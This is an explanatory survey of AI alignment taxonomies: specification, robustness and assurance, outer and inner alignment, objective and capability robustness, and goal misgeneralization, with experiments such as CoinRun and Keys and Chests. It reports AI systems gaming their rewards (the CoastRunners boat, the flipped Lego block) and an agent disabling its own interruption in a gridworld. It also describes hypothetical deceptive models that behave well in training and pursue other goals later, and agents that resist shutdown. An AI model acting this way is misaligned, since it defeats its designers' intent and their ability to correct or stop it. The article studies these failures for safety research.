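# Specification, robustness and goal misgeneralization: alternatives to the outer/inner alignment split

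## DeepMind's division into specification, robustness and assurance

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. They commonly divide failures into outer failures, where developers trained the system on the wrong objective, and inner failures, where the training objective was right but the system learned a different one. Several groups have classified the problems differently. In September 2018, safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed sorting the technical problems of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The paper that set out the outer/inner split appeared about nine months later.

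### Background

Developers of a machine learning system choose an objective function, which scores the system's performance, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters to improve the score, so developers don't write the system's behaviour by hand. This process is called training, and the use of the finished system in the world is called deployment. Much of the alignment literature concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts step by step in an environment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent's policy as a mapping from its past actions and observations to a probability distribution over its next action. A reward function assigns a number to every step, and the agent's objective is to maximize the average reward, or a total in which later rewards count for less.

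A good score in training does not determine what a system will do afterwards. As Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization*, training picks one function from a large family by its score on the training data, and two functions that both score well there may give different outputs on other inputs. Which one training produces depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on accidents such as the random starting values of its parameters. Distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later, raises the risk that the functions' differing outputs will matter.

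*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the outer/inner split. The base objective is the criterion the learning algorithm uses to select among possible models. In reinforcement learning, it is generally the expected total reward. A trained model may itself search, for instance through possible plans, for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. Such a model is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to produce. Outer alignment means the base objective matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment means the mesa-objective matches the base objective.

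Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might still go to the door, or it might go to the red objects just as competently. Going to the red objects would be a failure of inner alignment, provided that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. Later writers often drop this condition and use "inner alignment" broadly, for any learned goal.

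### The three categories

DeepMind's safety team opened its research blog on 27 September 2018 with "Building safe artificial intelligence: specification, robustness, and assurance", by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues. Announcing the post in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, Vika (2018) quoted their view that the three areas were broad enough to give "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research". Their aim was the fairly modest one of sorting research problems, so their categories can overlap more than those of a theory of causes could.

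*Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, adopted the scheme and defined each term. Specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling its activity before and during operation. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) uses a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. If the robot is rewarded for collecting dirt and discovers that it can puncture its own bag and pick up the same dirt forever, that is a specification problem. If it encounters a vase, an object absent from its training data, and breaks it, that is a robustness problem. Assurance problems concern whether people can interpret the robot's control policy and turn it off safely.

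The workshop's organizers placed eleven kinds of problem under the three headings:

| Category | Problem | The research task |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Reward hacking | Build systems that do not exploit differences between the written reward and the intended one, or find those differences |
| | Side effects | Give agents a reason to avoid needless disruption while they pursue an objective |
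| | Fairness | Keep historical prejudice and sampling bias in the data out of the system |
| Robustness | Adaptation | Detect changes in the environment and adjust to them |
| | Verification | Check meaningful properties of a system at scale |
| | Worst-case robustness | Train systems that never perform extremely poorly, or bound the probability that they will |
| | Safe exploration | Avoid catastrophic failures even during training |
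| Assurance | Interpretability | Determine before large-scale deployment whether a system works as intended |
| | Monitoring | Watch large systems in operation and diagnose faults |
| | Privacy | Prevent a trained system from revealing sensitive information in its training data |
| | Interruptibility | Keep a system safe when its supervisors may shut it down |

Robustness in this division covers both systems that stop working in new conditions and systems that remain competent but pursue the wrong goal. Later authors treat these as separate problems.

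Some of the placements are debatable. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an earlier DeepMind paper that Ortega co-wrote, had only two of the categories. Each of its small grid-shaped test environments has a reward function *R*, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function *R\**, which captures what the designers actually want. The paper classes a problem as one of robustness if *R* = *R\** and as one of specification if the two differ. In one environment, the agent's direct path to its goal crosses a cell that half of the time freezes it until the episode ends. A button off that path disables the freezing. Pressing the button earns the highest reward, but the designers want the agent to ignore it. Interruptibility is therefore a specification problem in 2017, whereas in 2019 it is an assurance problem. Both placements make sense, because the reward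 function causes the problem and an off-switch is a way to control the agent.

Leike and colleagues tested two reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden performance functions of the specification environments. The researchers expected this, since neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with specification problems. They left out interpretability and formal verification, which were harder to turn into gridworlds. That may be why assurance is not a category in the paper.

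### Ideal, design and revealed specification

Specification has an inner structure of its own, and this is the part of the scheme that bears most directly on the outer/inner split. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, distinguish three levels:

- The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of the objective that fully matches the designer's wishes. For a household robot it might be to move a mug from one place to another, within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else.
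- The design specification is what the designer actually builds into the system. For the robot, this could be a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalizes slowness or a wrong final position.
- The revealed specification is the behaviour that people observe when the system runs in the real world.

Shah and colleagues, who credit the same three levels to Ortega's group, nickname them wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

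The standard worked example is a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe first-hand in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The ideal specification was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, so they used it as the design specification. The revealed specification was to collect points by circling in an isolated lagoon, where the trained agent repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course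 in the normal way.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the title phrase for behaviour like this, which satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples. In another of them, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task description rather than the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. They add that a better algorithm can make matters worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

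In CoastRunners, the gap lies between the ideal and design specifications. The agent's behaviour closely matched the design, since it circled and the points rewarded circling. In the red-door maze, the designers want the agent to reach doors and reward it for reaching them, so the ideal and design specifications coincide. But the agent may still walk to a red object, which is a gap between the design and revealed specifications. Shah and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization.

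The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. The boat needed a different reward, since more practice on the same racecourse would only have made it better at circling. Rewriting the maze agent's reward would achieve little because it was already correct, and the agent instead needed some blue doors in training. The reward each agent earns also gives a rough way to tell the cases apart, since the boat scored high while behaving badly and the maze agent earns nothing when it behaves badly.

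*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both gaps can occur in one system, since developers may describe the goal imperfectly and the system may then also generalize badly. In principle, the gaps can also offset each other. *AI Safety Gridworlds* invites researchers to find algorithms that satisfy the hidden performance function even though the visible reward is wrong. Rudner and Toner describe one such approach, inverse reward design, in which the system treats its written objective as evidence about what is good rather than as a definitive statement of it. If this works, the system's behaviour departs from the design specification and comes closer to the ideal one.

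### How much a "specification problem" covers

Because there are three levels, "specification problem" could mean at least two things. It could be the mismatch between the ideal and design specifications, which amounts to a wrong training objective, or the whole gap between the ideal and revealed specifications, which includes anything that goes wrong between wish and behaviour.

The CSET brief does not formally define specification, and its wording supports two readings. When Rudner and Toner discuss cases, they mostly blame the written objective. For example, Amazon trained a tool for rating job applicants on the resumes of people it had hired before, and the tool learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner explain that the proxy goal (resemblance to past hires) differed from the actual goal (strong candidates), which is a gap between the ideal and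 design specifications. But they also say that designers aim to make the revealed specification match the ideal one, and they end their survey of methods by regretting that no widely applicable tool can ensure this. The overview that opens the CSET series likewise describes specification as ensuring that a system's behaviour aligns with its designer's intentions.

On balance, the sources support the wide reading of "specification problem", which covers more than outer misalignment. Ecoffet and colleagues, summarising Ortega and Maini's scheme, write that specification problems result from divergences between the goal intended for an agent and the behaviour it shows in practice. The maze agent that heads for red objects has a flawless base objective, so it is outer-aligned, but its behaviour still diverges from what the designers intended.

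On the wide reading, the categories overlap. The maze agent fails because the doors changed colour, and robustness also covers failure under changed conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of human hunger, which served evolution's "objective" in the ancestral environment and now contributes to obesity. They class it as a robustness problem, although by their own definition it could also be a specification problem.

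Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), also at DeepMind, use a narrower definition in *Alignment of Language Agents*, attributing misspecification to the gap between the ideal and the design specification. But they take "specification" to include the training environment and the learning algorithm as well as the reward. On their account, a designer who never considered what the agent should do in unfamiliar situations has misspecified the task, and they list distributional shift as a kind of misspecification. The maze agent's failure therefore still counts as misspecification, though for a different reason. Readers of this literature have to check how much each author counts as part of the design.

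### Why assurance stands apart

The outer/inner split sorts faults by where they arise. Assurance has no counterpart in it, because assurance covers ways of checking and controlling a system whatever caused the fault. The ICLR organizers come close to saying this in their entry on interpretability, where the task is to find out whether a system is "well specified and robust" before large-scale deployment. Assurance includes checking whether a system has these two properties. Someone monitoring the systems would notice the boat circling in the lagoon or the maze agent walking past the door, and an off-switch would stop either one.

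Assurance overlaps somewhat with specification. If an agent avoids shutdown because shutdown means less reward, the fault lies in its reward. Privacy also fits poorly under assurance. Keeping personal data out of a system's answers is a requirement on its behaviour, and looks more like part of the ideal specification than a method of inspection.

### Adoption

The scheme spread well beyond DeepMind, but its categories tended to become narrower. In the CSET overview, assurance is about whether human operators can easily analyse and understand a system, without the control that made up half of the ICLR definition. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) borrows CSET's three categories and uses assurance roughly as a synonym for interpretability. It also describes the three categories as important but insufficient for teams of humans and AI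 systems.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used the scheme to count research. They derived their categories from the DeepMind post and a list of topics by the funder Open Philanthropy, but searched for robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns its objective from people). Their search of a map of scientific publications found eight clusters containing 15,197 papers, not all of them about safety. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost exclusively with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. This partly reflects their choice of search terms. They left out "distributional shift", which was in DeepMind's description of robustness, because researchers use the term across so much of machine learning.

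*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar three-part division, which it attributes to "a classic safety engineering framework". Its headings are specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. Robustness has no heading of its own. Resistance to tampering comes under design, and robustness testing comes under verification.

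## Objective robustness and capability robustness

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) separated the two kinds of failure that DeepMind's robustness category had combined. This short note grew out of the discussions behind *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Mikulik co-wrote.

### Two ways to fail in a new situation

Training selects a model for doing well on the base objective, so Mikulik expects it to act competently and as intended in situations like those it trained on. In an unfamiliar situation, it may stop working altogether, or it may competently achieve some other objective. When the maze's doors turn blue, an agent that blunders into walls and one that walks straight to a red object both get no reward, but only the second has kept its skills.

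Mikulik considers the competent failure more dangerous in general, because a capable enough agent might hinder people who try to shut it down. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A self-driving car that fails to brake causes an accident, they write, but an agent with the wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. This contrast is probably slightly overstated, since an incompetent system in charge of a power grid could also do great harm.

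Mikulik proposed dividing robustness into two dimensions, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". The distinction matters because robust capabilities help only when the goal is right, whereas more robustness is always better if it is treated as a single quantity. For some systems, people might prefer that the system be totally confused in new situations than that it competently pursue the wrong goal.

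However, the two dimensions are hard to measure. Ordinary robustness, by contrast, is just the difference between a system's scores on the base objective in familiar and unfamiliar situations. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* suggested measuring capability robustness separately by inferring a reward function from the agent's behaviour in the new situations, training a fresh system to do equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps it needs. This assumes that one can infer a goal from behaviour, which became the most disputed part of the scheme.

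### Hubinger's definitions

Evan Hubinger, who also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, built the distinction into a set of definitions in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). He starts from the behavioral objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. He then considers the optimal policy for that objective, meaning how the agent would act if it never made mistakes. This lets him judge the agent's goal separately from its skill in pursuing it.

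| Property | What has it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | An agent | It takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | An agent | Acting optimally on its behavioral objective would involve nothing that people would judge bad |
| Outer alignment | An objective function | Every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned |
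| Objective robustness | An agent | Acting optimally on its behavioral objective would involve nothing that is bad by the base objective |
| Capability robustness | An agent | It performs well on its behavioral objective even outside the training distribution |
| Inner alignment | A mesa-optimizer | Acting optimally on its mesa-objective would involve nothing that is bad by the base objective |

Hubinger chose the definitions so that three implications would hold:

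- Inner alignment → objective robustness
- Outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment
- Intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

The first implication is that if a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective agrees with the base objective, its behavioral objective should agree with it too, because the model's behaviour should reveal the objective it is optimizing for. This assumes the model has some competence. A commenter in a later discussion pointed out that a person may have happiness as a goal and still often act in ways that don't bring it about, so an observer would infer a different goal.

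In the second implication, outer alignment connects the base objective to what people want, and objective robustness connects the behavioral objective to the base objective, so people would endorse the behavioral objective. The third implication adds the skill to carry it out. Suppose a maze agent is trying to reach doors, as its designers want, but gets lost in any maze larger than those it trained on. The agent is intent aligned but still fails.

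All three arrows run in one direction only. A model that has learned rules of thumb, without any internal search, has no mesa-objective and so cannot be inner aligned in Hubinger's narrow sense. It can still be objective robust if its rules lead to the right results in new situations. Inner alignment is therefore one route to objective robustness, available only for mesa-optimizers. Other writers use "inner alignment" in a broad sense, to mean what is here called objective robustness. Outer and inner alignment together do not guarantee good behaviour, because they leave out capability robustness.

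Hubinger applies the scheme to two familiar worries. Training a model to maximize the number of paperclips is a failure of outer alignment, since the objective would be bad even with perfect training and unlimited data. A deceptive model, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later, is a failure of objective robustness. The model is trying to do the wrong thing, so the problem is one of intent and not capability. Hubinger also rules out outer alignment, because his definition concerns models that perform optimally on all the data they meet, including after deployment, and a model that turns on its overseers is not performing optimally. If deception requires mesa-optimization, as he assumes, it is an inner alignment problem as well.

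### Two ways of grouping the parts

Hubinger's main diagram groups outer alignment with objective robustness and adds capability robustness afterwards. He also drew a version that groups the two kinds of robustness together, and considered the two diagrams equivalent. In a discussion of terminology that accompanied their experiments in June 2021, Koch and colleagues argued that some researchers meant something different by the second grouping. They called Hubinger's approach "objective-focused" and the alternative "generalization-focused", and credited the alternative to Rohin Shah.

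On the generalization-focused approach, a base objective is outer aligned if it encourages the behaviour people want on the training distribution. Everything else is a question of robustness, meaning whether the model generalizes acceptably. The practical argument for this weaker requirement is that developers can check how a model behaves in training, but can hardly check how their objective would score behaviour in every possible situation. Even if they could, it would not help much, because the scores an objective would give to behaviour outside training do not affect the model that training produces.

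In his Alignment Newsletter, Shah described worries about inner alignment as mainly worries about underspecification, a term from the wider machine learning literature for cases in which several models fit the training data but differ on other data. The newsletter gives the example of an epidemic model. Early infection counts can fit both a disease that spreads fast and passes quickly and one that spreads more slowly and lasts longer, but the two lead to very different forecasts.

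Abram Demski tried to reconcile the approaches in July 2021. Demski (2021), in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, first suggested tying intent alignment to the mesa-objective instead of the behavioral one. Outer and inner alignment would then give intent alignment directly, and the remaining requirement would be "inner robustness", competence at the mesa-objective in new situations. Objective robustness drops out of this version, which Demski regretted. A few days later he put both approaches into one and-or graph, a diagram of goals and subgoals in which arcs mark the subgoals that are jointly sufficient. Good behaviour sits at the top, and one can reach it by either path:

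| | Objective-focused path | Generalization-focused path |
|---|---|---|
| Outer part | The base objective agrees with what humans want | The base objective agrees with what humans want on the training distribution |
| Inner part | A mesa-objective exists and agrees with the base objective | The behavioral objective agrees with the base objective |
| Capability part | The system performs well on its mesa-objective in many situations | The system performs well on its behavioral objective in many situations |
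| Grouping | (outer + inner) + capability | outer + (inner + capability) |

The generalization-focused path has the advantage of not assuming that mesa-optimizers exist, and Shah doubted that real systems would have mesa-objectives as people usually understood the term. But Demski noticed that objective robustness, as he had first defined it, requires agreement with the base objective in new situations, and training gives no information about how behavior in those situations would score on the base objective. He thought developers could either rely on richer data and on learning algorithms with suitable built-in tendencies, or work on the mesa-objective directly, which would again assume that mesa-optimizers exist, as this path was meant to avoid doing.

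Shah preferred a mix of partial measures, such as training on deliberately difficult cases, or running several models and acting only when they all agree. These aim at acceptable behaviour rather than perfect agreement with an objective, so Demski changed his definition to say that a system is objective robust if its behavioral objective "generalizes acceptably". When Demski asked how to define "acceptable" without mentioning intentions, Shah replied that he did not hope to, and was happy for it to mean that the system is trying to do what people want. So the generalization-focused approach can do without mesa-objectives, but it still needs some idea of what a system is trying to do.

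### Whether behaviour reveals an objective

Hubinger defines the behavioral objective as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from behavior, but nobody had defined "perfect" here. A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* called this "thorny territory", and Koch and colleagues showed how much depends on that definition.

If the method for inferring an agent's objective assumes that the agent always acts optimally, it will find an objective under which everything the agent does is correct, including bumping into walls. No agent could then fail at its own behavioral objective, and capability robustness would be trivial. If the method allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which express an unusual preference. Using a limited sample of behavior does not help, because many objectives fit any such sample and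 predict different behavior elsewhere. Measuring competence against the base objective also fails, because an agent that does badly on the base objective will also appear to have a different one. Under most of these readings, objective robustness and capability robustness are no longer distinct.

Readers of *2-D Robustness* had raised the same question, asking for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. The best answer came from a commenter who described robots that plan by searching for movements that score well on a hand-written reward function. In a new setting the search may be too hard, and the robot moves badly although its reward function has not changed. Because people know the objective without inferring it from behaviour, they can tell that the search is at fault. The commenter added that experiments can often settle less obvious cases. For instance,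 if a little more training or a different prompt restores the right behaviour, that is evidence about which kind of failure occurred.

Koch and colleagues settled for a spectrum from cases where a model's skills fail to carry over to cases where its goal fails to carry over. In their experiments, they required only that describing an agent as pursuing a goal help predict its behavior.

Shah doubted the divide for another reason. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear boundary between the two kinds of robustness, so he preferred not to separate them as sharply. The robotics commenter, by contrast, expected capability failures to fade and alignment failures to get worse as models grow. If that is right, the distinction matters for deciding what to research, even if the boundary is blurred.

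Commenters also questioned the definition of outer alignment. It refers to models that perform optimally given infinite data, and they asked where the data would come from. Any real model receives a finite number of inputs, so a model that had memorized the right answers would score perfectly without seeming to intend anything. If memorizing models never count as intent aligned, no objective function can be outer aligned. Hubinger replied that to perform optimally, a model must give the best answer to every input it actually receives, in deployment as well as in training. This excludes a model that memorized only the training answers, but not one whose memorized answers happen to cover the deployment inputs too. He also accepted that a reward function may have no clear meaning over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment begins to break down in such cases.

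The reviewer questioned the third implication with the example of a well-meaning and possibly highly competent AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system, causing a catastrophe. The implication holds in this case only if the researcher's oversight counts as a failure of capability robustness. "Performs well" then has to exclude every catastrophic mistake, which is a lot to ask of any agent in an unfamiliar situation.

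### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, accepted Hubinger's definition of outer alignment, as he understood it, and concluded that if outer alignment holds, inner failures can come only from imperfect optimization. Hubinger did not want this conclusion. Wentworth takes the optimal policy to be the one with the highest expected reward over the training distribution. If a trained system behaves badly in deployment, either its policy was optimal in training, so the objective rewarded a bad policy and outer alignment failed, or the training process failed to find a better policy. By the same argument, a deceptive model that performs optimally in training is an outer alignment failure.

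Wentworth illustrates this with evolution, treating reproductive fitness as the objective and humans as the trained system. Wanting birth control did not reduce fitness in the ancestral environment, where none was available, but it does now. He calls this an outer failure because fitness in the old environment was a poor guide to fitness in the new one. Masturbation was always possible and presumably wasted some effort. It is an inner failure because a more thorough optimizer would have removed it.

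One commenter objected that training can never include every real-world danger, so this definition would count almost every failure in deployment as an outer alignment failure. Hubinger answered that he had meant the expectation to cover all data, including deployment data, so that outer alignment would depend only on the objective function. On that reading, birth control is no longer an outer alignment failure, because it still scores low on reproductive fitness in the modern environment.

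A further comment uses an example to show why the choice of data matters. A reward function gives +100 for stepping on lava, but the training levels contain no lava. If outer alignment concerns only the training distribution, this reward function counts as outer aligned. If inner alignment means behaving well according to the reward, an agent that walks into lava at every opportunity also counts as inner aligned. Anyone who limits outer alignment to training therefore has to judge behaviour in deployment by what people want, as Shah did, and not by the written reward.

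Wentworth later added an update that attributed the disagreement to definitions and restated the argument with three conditions for alignment: outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization. The remaining claim is narrower. Mesa-optimizers pose a separate problem only to the extent that they exploit weaknesses in the training process, because systems can generalize badly with or without an internal search. His biological example is a gene that biases fertilization in its own favour and spreads even though it makes the organism somewhat less fit.

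### The change of name

Koch and colleagues had chosen "objective robustness" partly to avoid this dispute, because many readers associated inner misalignment with mesa-optimization, which the experiments did not demonstrate. But the new term was also confusing, since "objective" is the usual word for what developers write down. In the 2022 version of the paper, they replaced "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization", a term Shah had proposed, to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. They also wanted a name that referred to generalization and did not depend on any notion of optimization. Under their test, a model with a misspecified reward still scores highly on that reward, as the boat does, while a model with a misgeneralized goal, like the maze agent, does not score highly on its reward.

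## Goal misgeneralization: definitions and experiments

Two papers from 2022 defined goal misgeneralization and supplied most of its standard examples. Langosco, Koch and colleagues published a later version of the 2021 experiments and added a formal definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Shah and colleagues proposed a broader definition that also covers systems that learn without reinforcement learning.

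### How training leaves the goal open

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. An agent that sought the coin and an agent that just ran to the right would have taken the same route and earned the same reward.

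Shah and colleagues describe this situation in general terms, using two settings of a model's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that both score well in training but differ at test. In CoinRun, θ₁ could be an agent that seeks the coin and θ₂ one that runs right, and only the model's built-in tendencies (its inductive bias) and chance determine which one training produces. A model can therefore learn a wrong goal whenever two such settings exist, but their existence doesn't show how likely this is.

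Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions:

1. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. An agent that trains on too few levels tends to memorize sequences of actions, and it simply breaks down in a new level.
2. There must be a proxy, meaning another reward function that correlates with the intended one in training and comes apart from it in the new environment.

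Neither condition guarantees a failure, but both are easy to meet, since most practical tasks need varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. The researchers expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because they depend on simpler features or bring reward more often. Varied obstacles teach the agent to play well, which lets it pursue a wrong goal competently, but only varied coin positions teach it that the coin is the goal.

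### Two definitions

On Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the test environment while acting in a goal-directed way. They make "goal-directed" precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what happened in one run. Either an agent pursuing some reward function R produced it, or a "device" did, which is a fixed rule d for turning observations into actions. Each explanation is a weighted mixture:

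P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over devices d

P(R) and P(d) are prior probabilities, chosen before looking at the behaviour. The policy counts as goal-directed if P(τ | agent) is greater than P(τ | device) on average over its trajectories. By Bayes' rule, the probability P(R | τ) that the policy is pursuing goal R is proportional to P(τ | R) · P(R).

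The researchers computed both mixtures for a 20-by-20 grid in which any accessible square could be the goal. The devices could sense only what kind of square lay directly ahead. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation:

| Behaviour | −log P(τ), agent mixture | −log P(τ), device mixture | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
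| Walks to the usual place although the goal is elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one path and moves at random until it meets that path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula classifies the policy that walks to the old location as an agent, and this policy earns no reward, so it is a case of goal misgeneralization. The policy that follows a memorized path is a capability failure. However, the researchers scripted all four behaviours, so the table shows only that the formula separates clear-cut cases. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For the video games, they instead guessed a plausible goal, and in CoinRun they tested the guess further.

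Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by what a model can do and how it behaves. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little extra training. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent any goal internally.

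The two definitions can classify the same behavior differently. Suppose the test levels of CoinRun put the coin on a high ledge, which the agent can reach only with a kind of jump that would take it long training to learn. The agent runs to the end of the level as usual. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization, because the agent is goal-directed and gets little reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because the agent could not have reached the coin whatever its goal. Their extra condition seems right, since correcting this agent's goal would not get it the coin. But the condition depends on what "quickly" means, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

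Their definition also covers systems that aren't agents. They mention an image classifier for skin lesions that was more likely to report cancer when the photograph contained a ruler, and they interpret its goal as detecting rulers. In such a case, the word "goal" adds little to the older description that the classifier relied on a misleading correlation.

### Coins, mazes and keys

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the CoinRun agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. They then trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomizing it in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomizing it in more levels reduced the failure further.

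Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it mostly hit coins by accident. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

In training the coin also lay next to a wall, so this behaviour fits the goal "reach the wall" as well as "move right". Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two by making the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, but theirs kept going through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

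The training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value something closer to being at the wall. A correct critic might therefore not be enough to produce an actor with the right goal.

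In a maze game, the researchers trained a mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They also varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large, so the success with 2 percent of coins does not carry over to every task.

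Another maze experiment tested whether an agent would follow color or shape. The agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow things, and the training reward was compatible with both goals.

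*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), a follow-up with over 1,000 agents, traced such agents' apparent preference for colour over shape to a less meaningful cause. Shrinking the game's images for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time. In a simpler maze without this flaw, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

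Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the agents' preferences to the colour channel each agent learned to use. An agent receives separate red, green and blue images, and yellow appears in both the red and the green one. Agents that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel later favoured green lines, and agents that had used the red channel favoured the gem. The choice of channel was arbitrary. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the training levels, equally capable agents developed different preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained only a handful of agents would probably never see such an outlier.

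In the coin and cheese experiments, the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training, but Keys and Chests shows that goal misgeneralization doesn't require a perfect match. In this maze, an agent picks up keys, uses one to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so that keys were scarce, and then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

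### Monsters, arithmetic and bad guides

Shah and colleagues looked for other kinds of goal misgeneralization. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. If the agent carries a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to gather shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes.

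In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although it had never received any reward for picking up a shield. Its goal lay somewhere between "shields only when there are monsters" and "shields always", since it still collected some apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters during training and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. Only the episode length changed between training and testing, and the agent itself created the unfamiliar situation by destroying the monsters.

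Similar failures can occur without a separate test phase. In another gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left, and it keeps learning throughout. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it cleared almost all the trees and earned near-zero reward for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where regrowth could stop completely, it never recovered. Whether this example fits the researchers' own definition is debatable, because a capability is supposed to need only quick tuning and the agent took a long time to learn restraint.

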